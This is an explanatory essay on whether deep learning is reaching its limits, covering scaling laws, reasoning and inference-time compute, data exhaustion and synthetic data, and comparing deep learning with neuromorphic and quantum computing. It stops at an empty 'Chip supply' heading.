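# Is deep learning nearing its limits? Its near-term progress compared with neuromorphic and quantum computing

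## What the question asks, and how the three kinds of computing work

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), from image recognition to chatbots. Engineers build a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic units. They adjust its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next, until the network makes few errors on a large body of data. Since about 2012, results have improved largely because developers have used bigger networks, more data and more compute (the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model).

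Researchers disagree about how long that can continue. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,058 research papers and concluded that progress along these lines was fast becoming economically and technically unsustainable. Its list of possible remedies included neuromorphic computing, whose chips imitate features of the brain, and quantum computing, which processes information in the states of atoms, photons or very cold circuits. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ishikawa, 2025) argued that neither is likely to displace deep learning in the near term.

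### Four meanings of "limit"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "limit", which writers use for at least four situations:

- Each further unit of compute buys a smaller improvement.
- Something that training needs, such as fresh text or electricity, runs out.
- Capability stops rising, so that new models can do no more than old ones.
- Progress continues but no longer pays for itself.

Any of these can hold without the others. Image recognition in the 2010s, for example, had steeply diminishing returns but no plateau. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, a contest in labelling photographs, after five or six days of training on two graphics chips. NoisyStudent, the leading system of 2019, trained for six days on about 1,000 of Google's specialised chips. Thompson and colleagues estimate that compute for leading systems grew roughly tenfold a year over that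 period, much of it from running more machines for longer. Error rates kept falling because developers kept adding compute, though each gain required far more than the one before.

A more recent case is the November 2026 report of AI100, a Stanford University project that convenes an expert panel every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the panel found scaling is running into shortages of data and compute, and that it also called the pace of the past five years unprecedented. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the panel's finding that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel saw no sign of AI's economic effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Capability was therefore still rising even though data and compute were running short and the investment had not yet paid off.

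These findings are compatible because developers can use compute in more than one way. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, which takes enormous amounts of new writing. Developers train reasoning models further by trial and reward, which teaches them to work through intermediate steps before answering. These models also use more compute while answering (inference-time compute). A shortage of text hurts pre-training most, and the panel saw frontier development shifting toward these other uses of compute.

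There has also been a plateau that more data could not have ended. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert explained that the shallow networks of the day could not learn the simple rule "exactly one of these two inputs is true". A longer chain of intermediate units would have solved this, but the computers of the 1960s were too slow for that, and researchers abandoned much of the work. The method limited progress first, and then a lack of compute limited it for decades.

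The four can affect one another. Diminishing returns raise the price of the next improvement, and if revenue does not rise too, investors may stop paying for the chips. That is a reason to track the four separately. For example, evidence that text is running out is only indirect evidence about what next year's models will be able to do.

### Neural networks and the chips that train them

A unit in a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the products. It then passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for instance one that turns negative sums into zero. A layer of 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs has a million weights. Written as a table, or matrix, *W*, they turn the layer's work into one line:

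*y* = *f*(*Wx*)

Here *x* is the list of inputs, *f* is the nonlinear function and *y* is the list of outputs, which becomes the input of the next layer. Without *f*, any stack of layers would reduce to a single matrix and could do no more than one layer.

Training starts from random weights. The network processes an example, such as a sentence with the next word hidden, and a formula scores how wrong its output is. The program must then work out which of perhaps billions of weights to change, and in which direction. Backpropagation does this by working backward from the error, layer by layer, using intermediate values that the computer stored on the way forward. Ishikawa stresses that one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the error with respect to every weight at once. The program moves each weight a small step down its slope, then repeats the procedure very many times on new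 examples.

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of many small multiplications that do not depend on one another. They can therefore run in parallel on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with thousands of small processors that apply the same instruction to different numbers. In 2009, researchers still found deep networks too slow for large-scale use. According to Thompson and colleagues, moving them to GPUs made them 5 to 15 times faster at first and more than 35 times faster by 2012. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, regard the mature programming tools for Nvidia's GPUs as a bigger advantage than the chips' design, because the tools make switching expensive.

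GPUs do have a weak spot, and rival designs aim at it. During training, the chip fetches a weight from memory and uses it on many pieces of text. When a language model writes an answer for a single user, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch the weights again and use each of them once. Patel and Singh describe the effect with a standard formula:

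achievable speed = min(*P*, *B* × *I*)

*P* is the chip's peak arithmetic rate, *B* is the rate at which memory delivers data, and *I* is the number of operations performed per byte fetched. Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it needs close to 300 operations per byte to reach its peak rate. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. When generating text for one user, the chip runs at well under 1% of its peak. Operators get around this partly by serving many users together, so that each fetched weight is used in more calculations. Reading from a separate memory chip also takes hundreds of times as much energy as a calculation on the processor.

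### Spiking neurons and neuromorphic chips

An ordinary unit passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron stays silent most of the time and occasionally sends a pulse. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a common version of the rule:

*V*(next) = *V* + *I* − *s* × *V*(threshold)

*V* is a stored quantity called the potential, and *I* is the input from other neurons, weighted by the strength of each connection. At each time step, the neuron adds the input to the potential. When the potential reaches the threshold, *s* is 1, and the neuron sends a pulse and subtracts the threshold from the potential. Otherwise, *s* is 0.

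If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and receives a steady input of 0.4 at each step, its potential climbs from 0 to 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and it fires. Firing subtracts 1, leaving 0.2. The next two inputs raise the potential to 0.6 and 1.0, so the neuron fires again and the cycle repeats. The firing rate of two pulses every five steps represents the value 0.4. An ordinary network would send that number once, so the extra steps are one source of delay in spiking networks.

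Many models add a leak, which lets the potential drift back to its resting level when no input comes. This leaky version still accounts for only 3 of 20 key properties of real neurons, according to a count cited in *IO Pad Integrity in Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Chips* (2026).

A neuromorphic chip builds such neurons, or something close to them, in hardware. It saves energy in two ways. First, small blocks of memory sit beside the circuits that use them, so data travels a shorter distance than in a GPU, where moving it uses a lot of energy. Second, the chip does work only when a pulse arrives, so a silent neuron needs no calculation or memory access. This second method saves less energy the more often neurons fire, and little if they fire at nearly every step. Some chips use only the first method. IBM's NorthPole, for example, keeps memory and computing together without relying strictly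 on spikes.

Training is harder because a pulse is all or nothing. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the output, so backpropagation has no slope to follow. Researchers either substitute a smooth approximation during training or train an ordinary network first and convert it. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, note that most neuromorphic processors still run models trained on GPUs or other conventional hardware.

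### Qubits, gates and errors

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two, which physicists describe with two numbers called amplitudes, *a* and *b*, where |*a*|² + |*b*|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². The measurement also destroys the combination, leaving the qubit in the state that was measured.

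Describing *n* qubits takes up to 2ⁿ amplitudes. Preskill (2018) points out in *Quantum Computing in the NISQ era and beyond* that a full description of a few hundred qubits may need more bits than there are atoms in the visible universe. But measuring *n* qubits returns only *n* ordinary bits, drawn at random according to the amplitudes, so a quantum computer can't simply try every answer at once and return the best one. Instead, the programmer chooses a sequence of gates, which are operations on one or two qubits that change the amplitudes, so that wrong answers mostly cancel out and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for certain problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Preskill expects only modest gains for hard search problems in general.

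Errors are the main engineering obstacle. Qubits must interact with each other and with the control equipment while staying almost perfectly isolated from everything else. Preskill put the error rate of the best two-qubit gates in 2018 at somewhat above 0.1%. Hardware has improved since, but errors still add up over long calculations. At an error rate of 0.1% per gate, a calculation of 1,000 gates runs without error about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and one of 10,000 gates about once in 22,000 attempts.

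An ordinary computer can protect a bit by keeping three copies and taking a majority vote, which cuts an error rate of 1% to about 0.03%. Quantum physics forbids copying an unknown state, and measuring a qubit disturbs it. Quantum error correction therefore spreads the information of one logical qubit across the correlations among many physical qubits, the individual hardware units. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of physical qubits still agree, which shows where an error has occurred without revealing the protected information. If the physical qubits are reliable enough, using more of them makes the logical qubit more reliable. Because each logical qubit requires many physical ones, a machine may have far fewer qubits available for a long calculation than its advertised total.

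### What a fair comparison needs

Thompson and colleagues list both neuromorphic and quantum hardware as alternatives to the GPU, but the two would help in different ways. A neuromorphic chip mostly runs neural networks, and it competes on energy use and delay. If such chips came to dominate the market, deep learning would continue as a method on different hardware. Supplying chips for deep learning has been the neuromorphic field's main commercial route for some time. IEEE Spectrum's *Neuromorphic Chips Are Destined for Deep Learning—or Obscurity* reported in 2017 that much of the neuromorphic community already defined success as supplying low-power chips for this purpose. Some researchers hoped for more. Bruno Olshausen, a neuroscientist at Berkeley, suggested that the technology might one day produce more sophisticated results than deep learning ever could, which would mean a change of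 method.

A quantum computer would speed up particular algorithms, so its value to AI depends on whether those algorithms make up much of the work. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (Gundlach, Kukina and colleagues, 2025) found only small theoretical improvements for matrix multiplication, the core of deep learning. Researchers also study quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable parameters, trained somewhat like ordinary neural networks. These would come closer to replacing deep learning, but they cannot use backpropagation directly, because measuring the intermediate values destroys the state that the calculation needs.

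A comparison of deep learning with neuromorphic or quantum computing should start from the same task at the same accuracy. In the *IEEE Spectrum* article, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, objected that the early neuromorphic demonstrations ran an old and less accurate form of deep learning. In Dally's view, any energy advantage disappeared once accuracy was taken into account. Nvidia sells competing chips, but a fair comparison still requires equal accuracy.

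Once the task and accuracy are fixed, systems can be compared on time, energy and cost. Time needs two measures, because a chip can answer one user quickly and still serve fewer users per hour. Patel and Singh use tokens per second, delay, tokens per joule and tokens per dollar, and warn that improving one usually worsens another. Testing with a single user favors a GPU's rivals, for the reason given above. Measurements are a better guide than specifications. In independent tests, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion operations a second, against an advertised 1,307 trillion.

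Neuromorphic and quantum computers should also be compared with the best conventional computing available. Preskill defines a quantum speed-up as beating the best classical hardware running the best classical algorithm for the same task, though a slower quantum machine might still be worth having if it were cheaper or used less power. Conventional hardware also keeps improving. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, could read about 2 trillion bytes a second from memory, and its later B200 can read 8 trillion, so a machine designed to beat the A100 would have to compete with the B200 by the time it was ready.

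## What scaling laws predict about returns to more computing power

Better chips help deep learning only if more compute still makes better models. Researchers use scaling laws to estimate the return on extra compute. They train a series of models of increasing size, measure how well each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a formula to the results. Developers can then use the formula to forecast how well a much more expensive model will perform.

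### The basic law

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its score on each token is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the loss is the average score over a large body of text. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%, so lower is better.

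In its simplest form, the law is:

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*C* is the compute spent on training, and *L*(*C*) is the resulting loss. *L*∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant *A* sets its size, and the exponent *α* sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

If *α* is 0.05 and the reducible loss starts at 1, ten times the compute lowers that loss to 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Another tenfold increase lowers it to 0.79, and a third to 0.71. Each tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by the same 11%, so the absolute gain gets smaller each time. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute.

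This curve never goes completely flat, so the formula predicts that more compute will always help, though by diminishing amounts. Progress could stop only because of something outside the formula, such as a shortage of data or money, or real models departing from the fitted curve.

The exponent of 0.05 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (mostly the network's weights). The loss followed a straight line on a logarithmic chart and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end. For a given number of parameters, deep and narrow networks did about as well as shallow and wide ones. Kaplan's group did not fit an *L*∞ term, so the loss in their formula shrinks toward zero, although they noted that the real curve must flatten before it gets there.

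### Dividing compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division by training more than 400 models. They used a formula with two variables:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* corresponds to *L*∞. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training text.

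The numbers published in the original Chinchilla paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colors of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit missed many of the points, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged errors instead of adding them up. Rounding the exponents added to the error.

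| Fit | *E* | *A* | *α* | *B* | *β* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.35 | 2,085.4 | 0.37 |

The original formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected one gives about 20, which matches two other methods in the 2022 paper and Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's group trained to test their advice. The error therefore doesn't change the practical advice to grow the model and the data at about the same rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and reached the same conclusion.

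Kaplan's group had recommended putting most new compute into bigger models. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian et al., 2024) traced the disagreement to details such as whether to count the last layer's computation and how to tune the training settings at each model size. Extrapolations can therefore depend heavily on small choices in small experiments.

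The correction also changes the returns to compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. If a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and tokens, the two penalties shrink together as compute grows, with an exponent of *αβ*/(*α* + *β*), or about 0.18 for the corrected fit. Ten times the compute then cuts the reducible loss by about a third, and halving that loss takes about 50 times the compute, far less than the million times in the first example.

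The philosopher Toby Ord made the million-fold figure well known by pointing out in his essay *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that halving the loss from 6 to 3 in Kaplan's chart took a million times the compute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, Ord said that every further halving of the remaining error would take another million-fold increase. That is a fair reading of Kaplan's formula, which has no floor. If there is a floor, fifty times the compute halves the reducible part of the loss, but no amount of compute could halve a total loss of 3 to 1.5 if the floor is 1.82.

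For large models, most of the predicted loss is irreducible, meaning that more parameters or training data would not remove it. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.97, of which only about 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92. The value of that improvement depends on how much it changes what the model can do.

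### Training on limited data

The two-variable formula assumes that every training token is new. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion. At some point developers have to reuse text, and the formula counts a repeated page the same as a new one.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, propose a version that can:

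*L* = *E* + (*L*₀ − *E*) × *h*/(1 + *h*), where *h* = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*T*^*β* + *cN*^*γ*/*D*^*δ*

Here *D* counts only unique examples, and *T* counts every example the model sees, including repeats. *L*₀ is the loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that is ln(32,000), or about 10.4. The first two terms of *h* are penalties for too small a model and too little training. The last term is a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a large model memorizes its training examples and gets worse at new ones.

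The overfitting term comes much closer to setting a hard limit on returns to compute. If *D* stays fixed, the lowest achievable loss rises once the model exceeds a certain size, even with unlimited compute. In one experiment with 60,000 images of handwritten digits, the best size was around 250,000 parameters. With *D* fixed, the loss eventually levels off above *E*, and only more unique data can lower it. Until then, compute can partly substitute for data, because repeated training on the same examples still reduces the penalty for too little training.

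Bryant and Liu tested the formula by fitting it to runs that used less computing power or less data, then forecasting the rest. It had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 comparisons with older formulas, covering their own small experiments and five published sets of language model results. One of the two exceptions was forecasting the runs that used the most computing power for a small language model trained on children's stories. Each fit also holds only for a given architecture, dataset and training method. Developers change all of these between generations of models, so a limit for this year's method may not apply to next year's.

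### A 2020 forecast and its revision

Thompson and colleagues based their 2020 warning on a different kind of scaling law. They looked at how error had fallen across the field as compute rose, using results from more than 1,000 papers on image recognition and four other tasks rather than training their own models.

In networks whose number of parameters has to grow with the number of training examples, *n*, compute grows at least as fast as *n*². According to statistical theory, error can fall no faster than 1/√*n*. Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 times the examples and 16 times the compute.

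In practice, the returns were much worse. In the best fit for ImageNet, compute rose with the ninth power of performance (the inverse of the error rate), so halving the error took about 500 times the compute. The plausible range was from the seventh power to the fourteenth, and compute explained only 43% of the variation between models. Because few papers reported how many operations they used, the group also made a rougher estimate from the number of processors, their speed and the training time, which gave an exponent of about 14.

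Thompson's group then extended the trend from the best ImageNet error at the time, 11.5%. They calculated that reaching 5% would take about 100,000 times more compute and cost around $100 billion. This matches the steeper exponent, since (11.5/5)¹⁴ is a little over 100,000. A different curve that fitted the past data about equally well gave a cost of $10 billion billion. The group called the trend unsustainable because nobody expected a developer to pay either sum.

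By 2022, when Thompson and colleagues published a revision covering 1,527 papers, the lowest error had fallen to 9.0%. They estimated that reaching 5% would cost about $1 billion, a hundredth of their forecast two years earlier, and take a hundredth of the compute. Some of that drop came from better methods and some from refitting the curve to more data. The steepness of the curve changed less than the estimated cost, and halving the error would still take more than 5,000 times the compute.

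The forecast was right about diminishing returns but did not predict well what a given result would cost. Its 2022 revision also leaves out the systems that came to matter most, models that generate language, because it covers only tests with exact right and wrong answers.

Controlled experiments like Kaplan's may overstate the returns to more computing power. If small versions of a model perform unusually badly, the curve from small to large looks steep, and extending it overestimates how well larger versions will perform. The published trend for one family of image models, NASNet, implied an error of 6.85% at the scale of the largest vision models, more than two percentage points lower than any real system had achieved.

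### Prediction error and ability

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more basic objection in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", an essay for the magazine *Nautilus*. Marcus accepted that some measures improve steadily as models grow, but argued that they don't measure comprehension. A model can get better at guessing the next word by picking up phrasing and associations, without understanding the text any better. He also pointed out that scaling laws are only observations and might stop holding, as Moore's law did, and he cited evidence that larger models had become more fluent but not more trustworthy. He recommended combining neural networks with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules as ordinary programs do.

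Chinchilla's test results, published the same month, gave some support to both sides. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an earlier model trained with the same compute but four times the parameters and a quarter of the data. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, Chinchilla's loss was only about 4% lower, and some of that difference may come from overlap between the articles and its training data. Yet this small gain in prediction came with a larger gain on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 67.6%, removing about a fifth of the errors. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, which are among those that depend most on reasoning.

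After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus restated the case in *The New York Times*, arguing that scaling alone would not lead to AI with the breadth of human ability and that scaled-up models would keep making things up and reasoning unreliably.

Marcus's 2022 claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has turned out to be wrong. Models' reasoning improved quickly, with some of the largest gains in mathematics. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, reads from OpenAI's charts that scores on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from about 26% to 88% over the training of two successive reasoning models, o1 and o3. Marcus's narrower claim, that larger models and more text would not be enough, is better supported, because those gains depended on a new stage of training. He has also argued that models that write and run code to solve problems are already partway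 to the hybrids he recommended. The distinction between loss and comprehension is still valid, as is the complaint about reliability, since models still state falsehoods with confidence.

Marcus's point that lower loss doesn't guarantee better understanding also weakens the case for pessimism about scaling, because a model's abilities could still improve quickly while its loss falls slowly.

*Effective Frontiers* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of where scaling laws come from that helps to explain this. It treats a task as a long list of separate patterns, a few common and most rare, with the frequency of the *k*-th pattern proportional to *k*^(−*s*). A model learns the common patterns first, and the reducible loss is the combined frequency of the patterns it has not yet learned. If *s* is 1.5, halving the reducible loss requires learning four times as many patterns, and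 the model needs eight times as much data to encounter them. The theory assumes that patterns are independent, which is only approximately true of real language.

If this is roughly right, further reductions in loss come from learning ever rarer patterns. Some of these will be trivia, but others could be a step that an expert uses in an unusual proof, or the cause of an obscure software fault. The loss weights a pattern by how often it appears in text, which is a poor measure of its value.

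Loss is a less reliable guide to ability on long tasks, where a modest gain in accuracy per step can greatly increase how much useful work a model completes. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such tasks. At 99.5%, it will finish about 61%. Halving the error per step also roughly doubles the length of task that the model can complete half the time. This example is simplified, since models can notice and correct mistakes in real tasks, and errors tend to cluster.

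### Reasoning training and inference-time compute

The laws so far describe pre-training. Developers have other ways to improve a model, and two of them involve reasoning.

In reinforcement learning on reasoning, the model attempts many problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or coding problems. When an answer is correct, the training program adjusts the weights to make the reasoning steps that led to it more likely. A shortage of new text limits this training less, because the model produces its own attempts. But a long attempt may yield only one piece of information, whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that this kind of training gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training does.

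Reinforcement learning helps a model give somewhat better answers at the same length and teaches it to use much longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one case that Ord examined. Most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from this extra length, and so from inference-time compute.

A simple way to use inference-time compute is to generate several answers and pick the best. If a model is right 10% of the time, 20 independent attempts will include a correct answer about 88% of the time. Recognizing the correct answer is easier in mathematics or programming than in, say, historical judgment. Making 20 attempts hardly helps if the model has almost no chance of solving the problem.

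In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how far extra computing power at the time of answering can replace a larger model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions. They trained one copy of the model to revise its own answers and another to score each step of a solution. They then sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty and chose the best method for each level. Repeated revision worked better on easier questions, while harder ones often needed a search across different approaches. Matching the method to the difficulty took about a quarter of the compute to do as well as simply generating many answers and picking the best.

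They next compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, which gave a single answer with no extra reasoning. Both were allowed the same total amount of computing for training and answering. The small model did better on easy and intermediate questions, and on some hard ones, depending on how much the model would be used.

The small model's advantage depends on how much text the models generate. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two. If both models generate as much text as they were trained on, the compute saved on training lets the small model use about 53 times as much compute on each answer as it normally would. That figure rises to about 400 if they generate only a tenth as much text, and falls to about 18 if they generate ten times as much, which makes the larger model the better choice for hard questions.

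Extra inference-time compute helped very little on the hardest questions, where a larger model was a better use of compute. The comparison also left out the compute needed to judge difficulty, which involved generating 2,048 answers to every question. So inference-time compute can replace some pre-training, mainly when the model already has a reasonable chance of success and total use is low.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later reported a larger gap in model size. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a well-chosen search method beat one with 405 billion on two mathematics tests, whose answers are again easy to check.

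Distillation can make such gains cheaper to use. A large or slow model generates answers, often with its reasoning written out, and a smaller model trains on them. After this one-time expense, the smaller model can reproduce part of the ability at a lower price per answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models trained on the output of its much larger R1. However, distillation mainly spreads existing abilities, since somebody has to build the stronger model first.

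Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. *The Scaling Paradox* cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that algorithmic progress cuts the requirement by a factor of about three each year, while developers also use about four times more compute. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year. As Ord argues, algorithmic progress only lowers the compute needed at the start and leaves the curve as steep as before, but that reduction still matters a lot. At twelvefold growth a year, the fiftyfold increase that halves the reducible loss takes about 19 months. With algorithmic progress alone, it would take about three and a half years.

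### What reasoning costs

Ord's main objection to the reasoning route is its price. A developer pays for pre-training once and spreads the cost over every user, but pays for inference-time compute each time somebody asks a question. If a model needs to generate 30 times as much text to reach its best scores, serving it at that level costs about 30 times as much, and gaining more customers doesn't lower the cost per answer.

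Ord also reports that, across several models and tests, raising a score from 20% to 80% commonly takes about 100 times the inference-time compute, while the same gain from reinforcement learning takes about 10,000 times the training compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started with almost no reinforcement learning. When it makes up 1% of the total training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected the other leading companies to make perhaps one more inexpensive jump, and estimated that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would require a million times more reinforcement learning.

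The reasoning about costs is sound, but the numbers are rough. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 chart, so Ord had to infer the scale from the axis. The million-fold estimate combines several such readings, and Ord calls it an educated guess. The calculation also assumes the training method stays the same. If developers find ways for models to learn more from each attempt, the next improvement will take less computing power, as happened in image recognition between 2020 and 2022. Models have kept improving in the year since Ord wrote, which doesn't refute the arithmetic but is evidence against reading it as a forecast that progress will soon stop.

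Whether the price is too high also depends on the task. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord gives the example of an early version of o3 working on a puzzle that a person would solve for less than $5, where heavy spending makes little sense. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that such costs will probably hold back widespread use, but suggests that a $100,000 query could still be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not. The buyer would then compare the price with the cost of months of specialists' work.

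## Estimates of the data, chips, electricity and money still available

Developers can use scaling laws to estimate how much compute a better model needs, but they still have to obtain it. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Each increase requires more text, chips, electricity and money. Researchers project the supply of each input and the demand for it to estimate when demand will catch up with supply.

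### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much text people have published on the web, and later updated the figures to 2024. They started from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, and took the average length of a page from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes:

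250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

All of these inputs are uncertain, most of all the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. The group ran simulations over the full range of each input and got a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Much of the text on the web is low quality. The group judged that, after removing duplicates, developers could train on the best 10% to 40% without losing much performance. A model can also train on the same text several times, which they counted as equivalent to having up to five times as much data. The two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

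The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in a little over four years. The group combined this trend with a projection of how much data future compute budgets would require, and estimated that training sets would reach that size between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers who train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run would get there about a year sooner.

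The high estimate of the raw stock of text is 16 times the low one, but the projected exhaustion dates span only six years because demand grows exponentially. Finding ten times as much text would delay exhaustion by about two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the total to 3 quadrillion tokens, but using them would add only a year and a half and seriously compromise users' privacy. Paying people to write wouldn't help much either. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

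A more recent estimate, in the LessWrong post *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, points to a similar date. It finds enough text for the largest models of 2026, but those of 2028 would need 4.5 times as much text as is available. The post relies on guesses about unpublished training runs, and a better estimate is hard to make. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their training sets, so outsiders can't tell how much of the available text they have already used.

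### Substitutes for new text

Repeating existing text is the simplest substitute for new text. Muennighoff and colleagues, whose experiments Villalobos and colleagues drew on, found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for the loss of up to three quarters of the original text. The benefit runs out at somewhere between 3 and 15 times the unique data. The 2028 date already includes a fivefold allowance for repetition, so repetition isn't an extra reserve.

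Pictures and video might add to the stock of training data. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* counts an image or a second of video as about 22 tokens, which would add roughly 400 trillion tokens. Plausible estimates range from 2 to 290 tokens per image, however, and nobody has shown that a large collection of videos teaches a model to reason about text. Even tripling the stock would delay the date it runs out by only 15 months.

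The remaining option is synthetic data, which is text written by models. It is plentiful, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, but its quality is a concern. Model output contains fewer of the rare and odd things that people write, and after several rounds of training models on other models' output, the text becomes uniform and unrealistic. Researchers call this model collapse. It is mainly a danger when synthetic text replaces human text, and keeping human text in the training data can prevent it.

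Showing that synthetic data can be used without causing collapse is a much weaker result than showing that it can replace human text, though. A Stanford HAI review found no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training. Mixing the two sometimes made training five to ten times faster, but the final models were no better than those trained on only real data. Training on synthetic text alone has worked mostly for small models and narrow tasks.

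Results are better where a program can check the answers. A model can write many solutions to a coding problem, run them all, and keep those that pass the tests. Epoch AI estimated what it might cost to do this for a whole pre-training run. Suppose a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens, generates the data for a successor with ten times the training compute. The successor needs about 3.2 times as many tokens. Reasoning step by step improves the older model's output about as much as ten times the training compute would, and makes it ten times as expensive to run. With the operation counts from the previous section:

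- generating the data takes 2*N* × 3.2*D* × 10, or about 63*ND* operations
- training the successor takes 10 × 6*ND*, or 60*ND* operations

Synthetic data would therefore roughly double the compute needed. Epoch AI called this very speculative because nobody had yet shown synthetic data working at that scale, but it illustrates how a shortage of data could increase the need for compute.

Reinforcement learning already turns compute into data in this way. DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute to play out games for its Go program AlphaGo Zero than to train the network. Developers can still run short of good problems whose answers can be checked reliably, especially outside mathematics and programming. Stanford HAI reports that synthetic data helps in later stages of training, including reinforcement learning and reasoning.

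Developers can also get more out of the text they have by removing duplicates and selecting good text. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, whose developers focused on this. Its report describes the model's results on several tests as comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. That seems generous, since the report's own chart for the 2025 AIME competition shows Olmo 3 at 78.1% and Grok 4 at 92.7%. Filtering is also becoming more necessary because, according to one analysis, AI has written more than half of new online content since January 2025.

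### Chip supply

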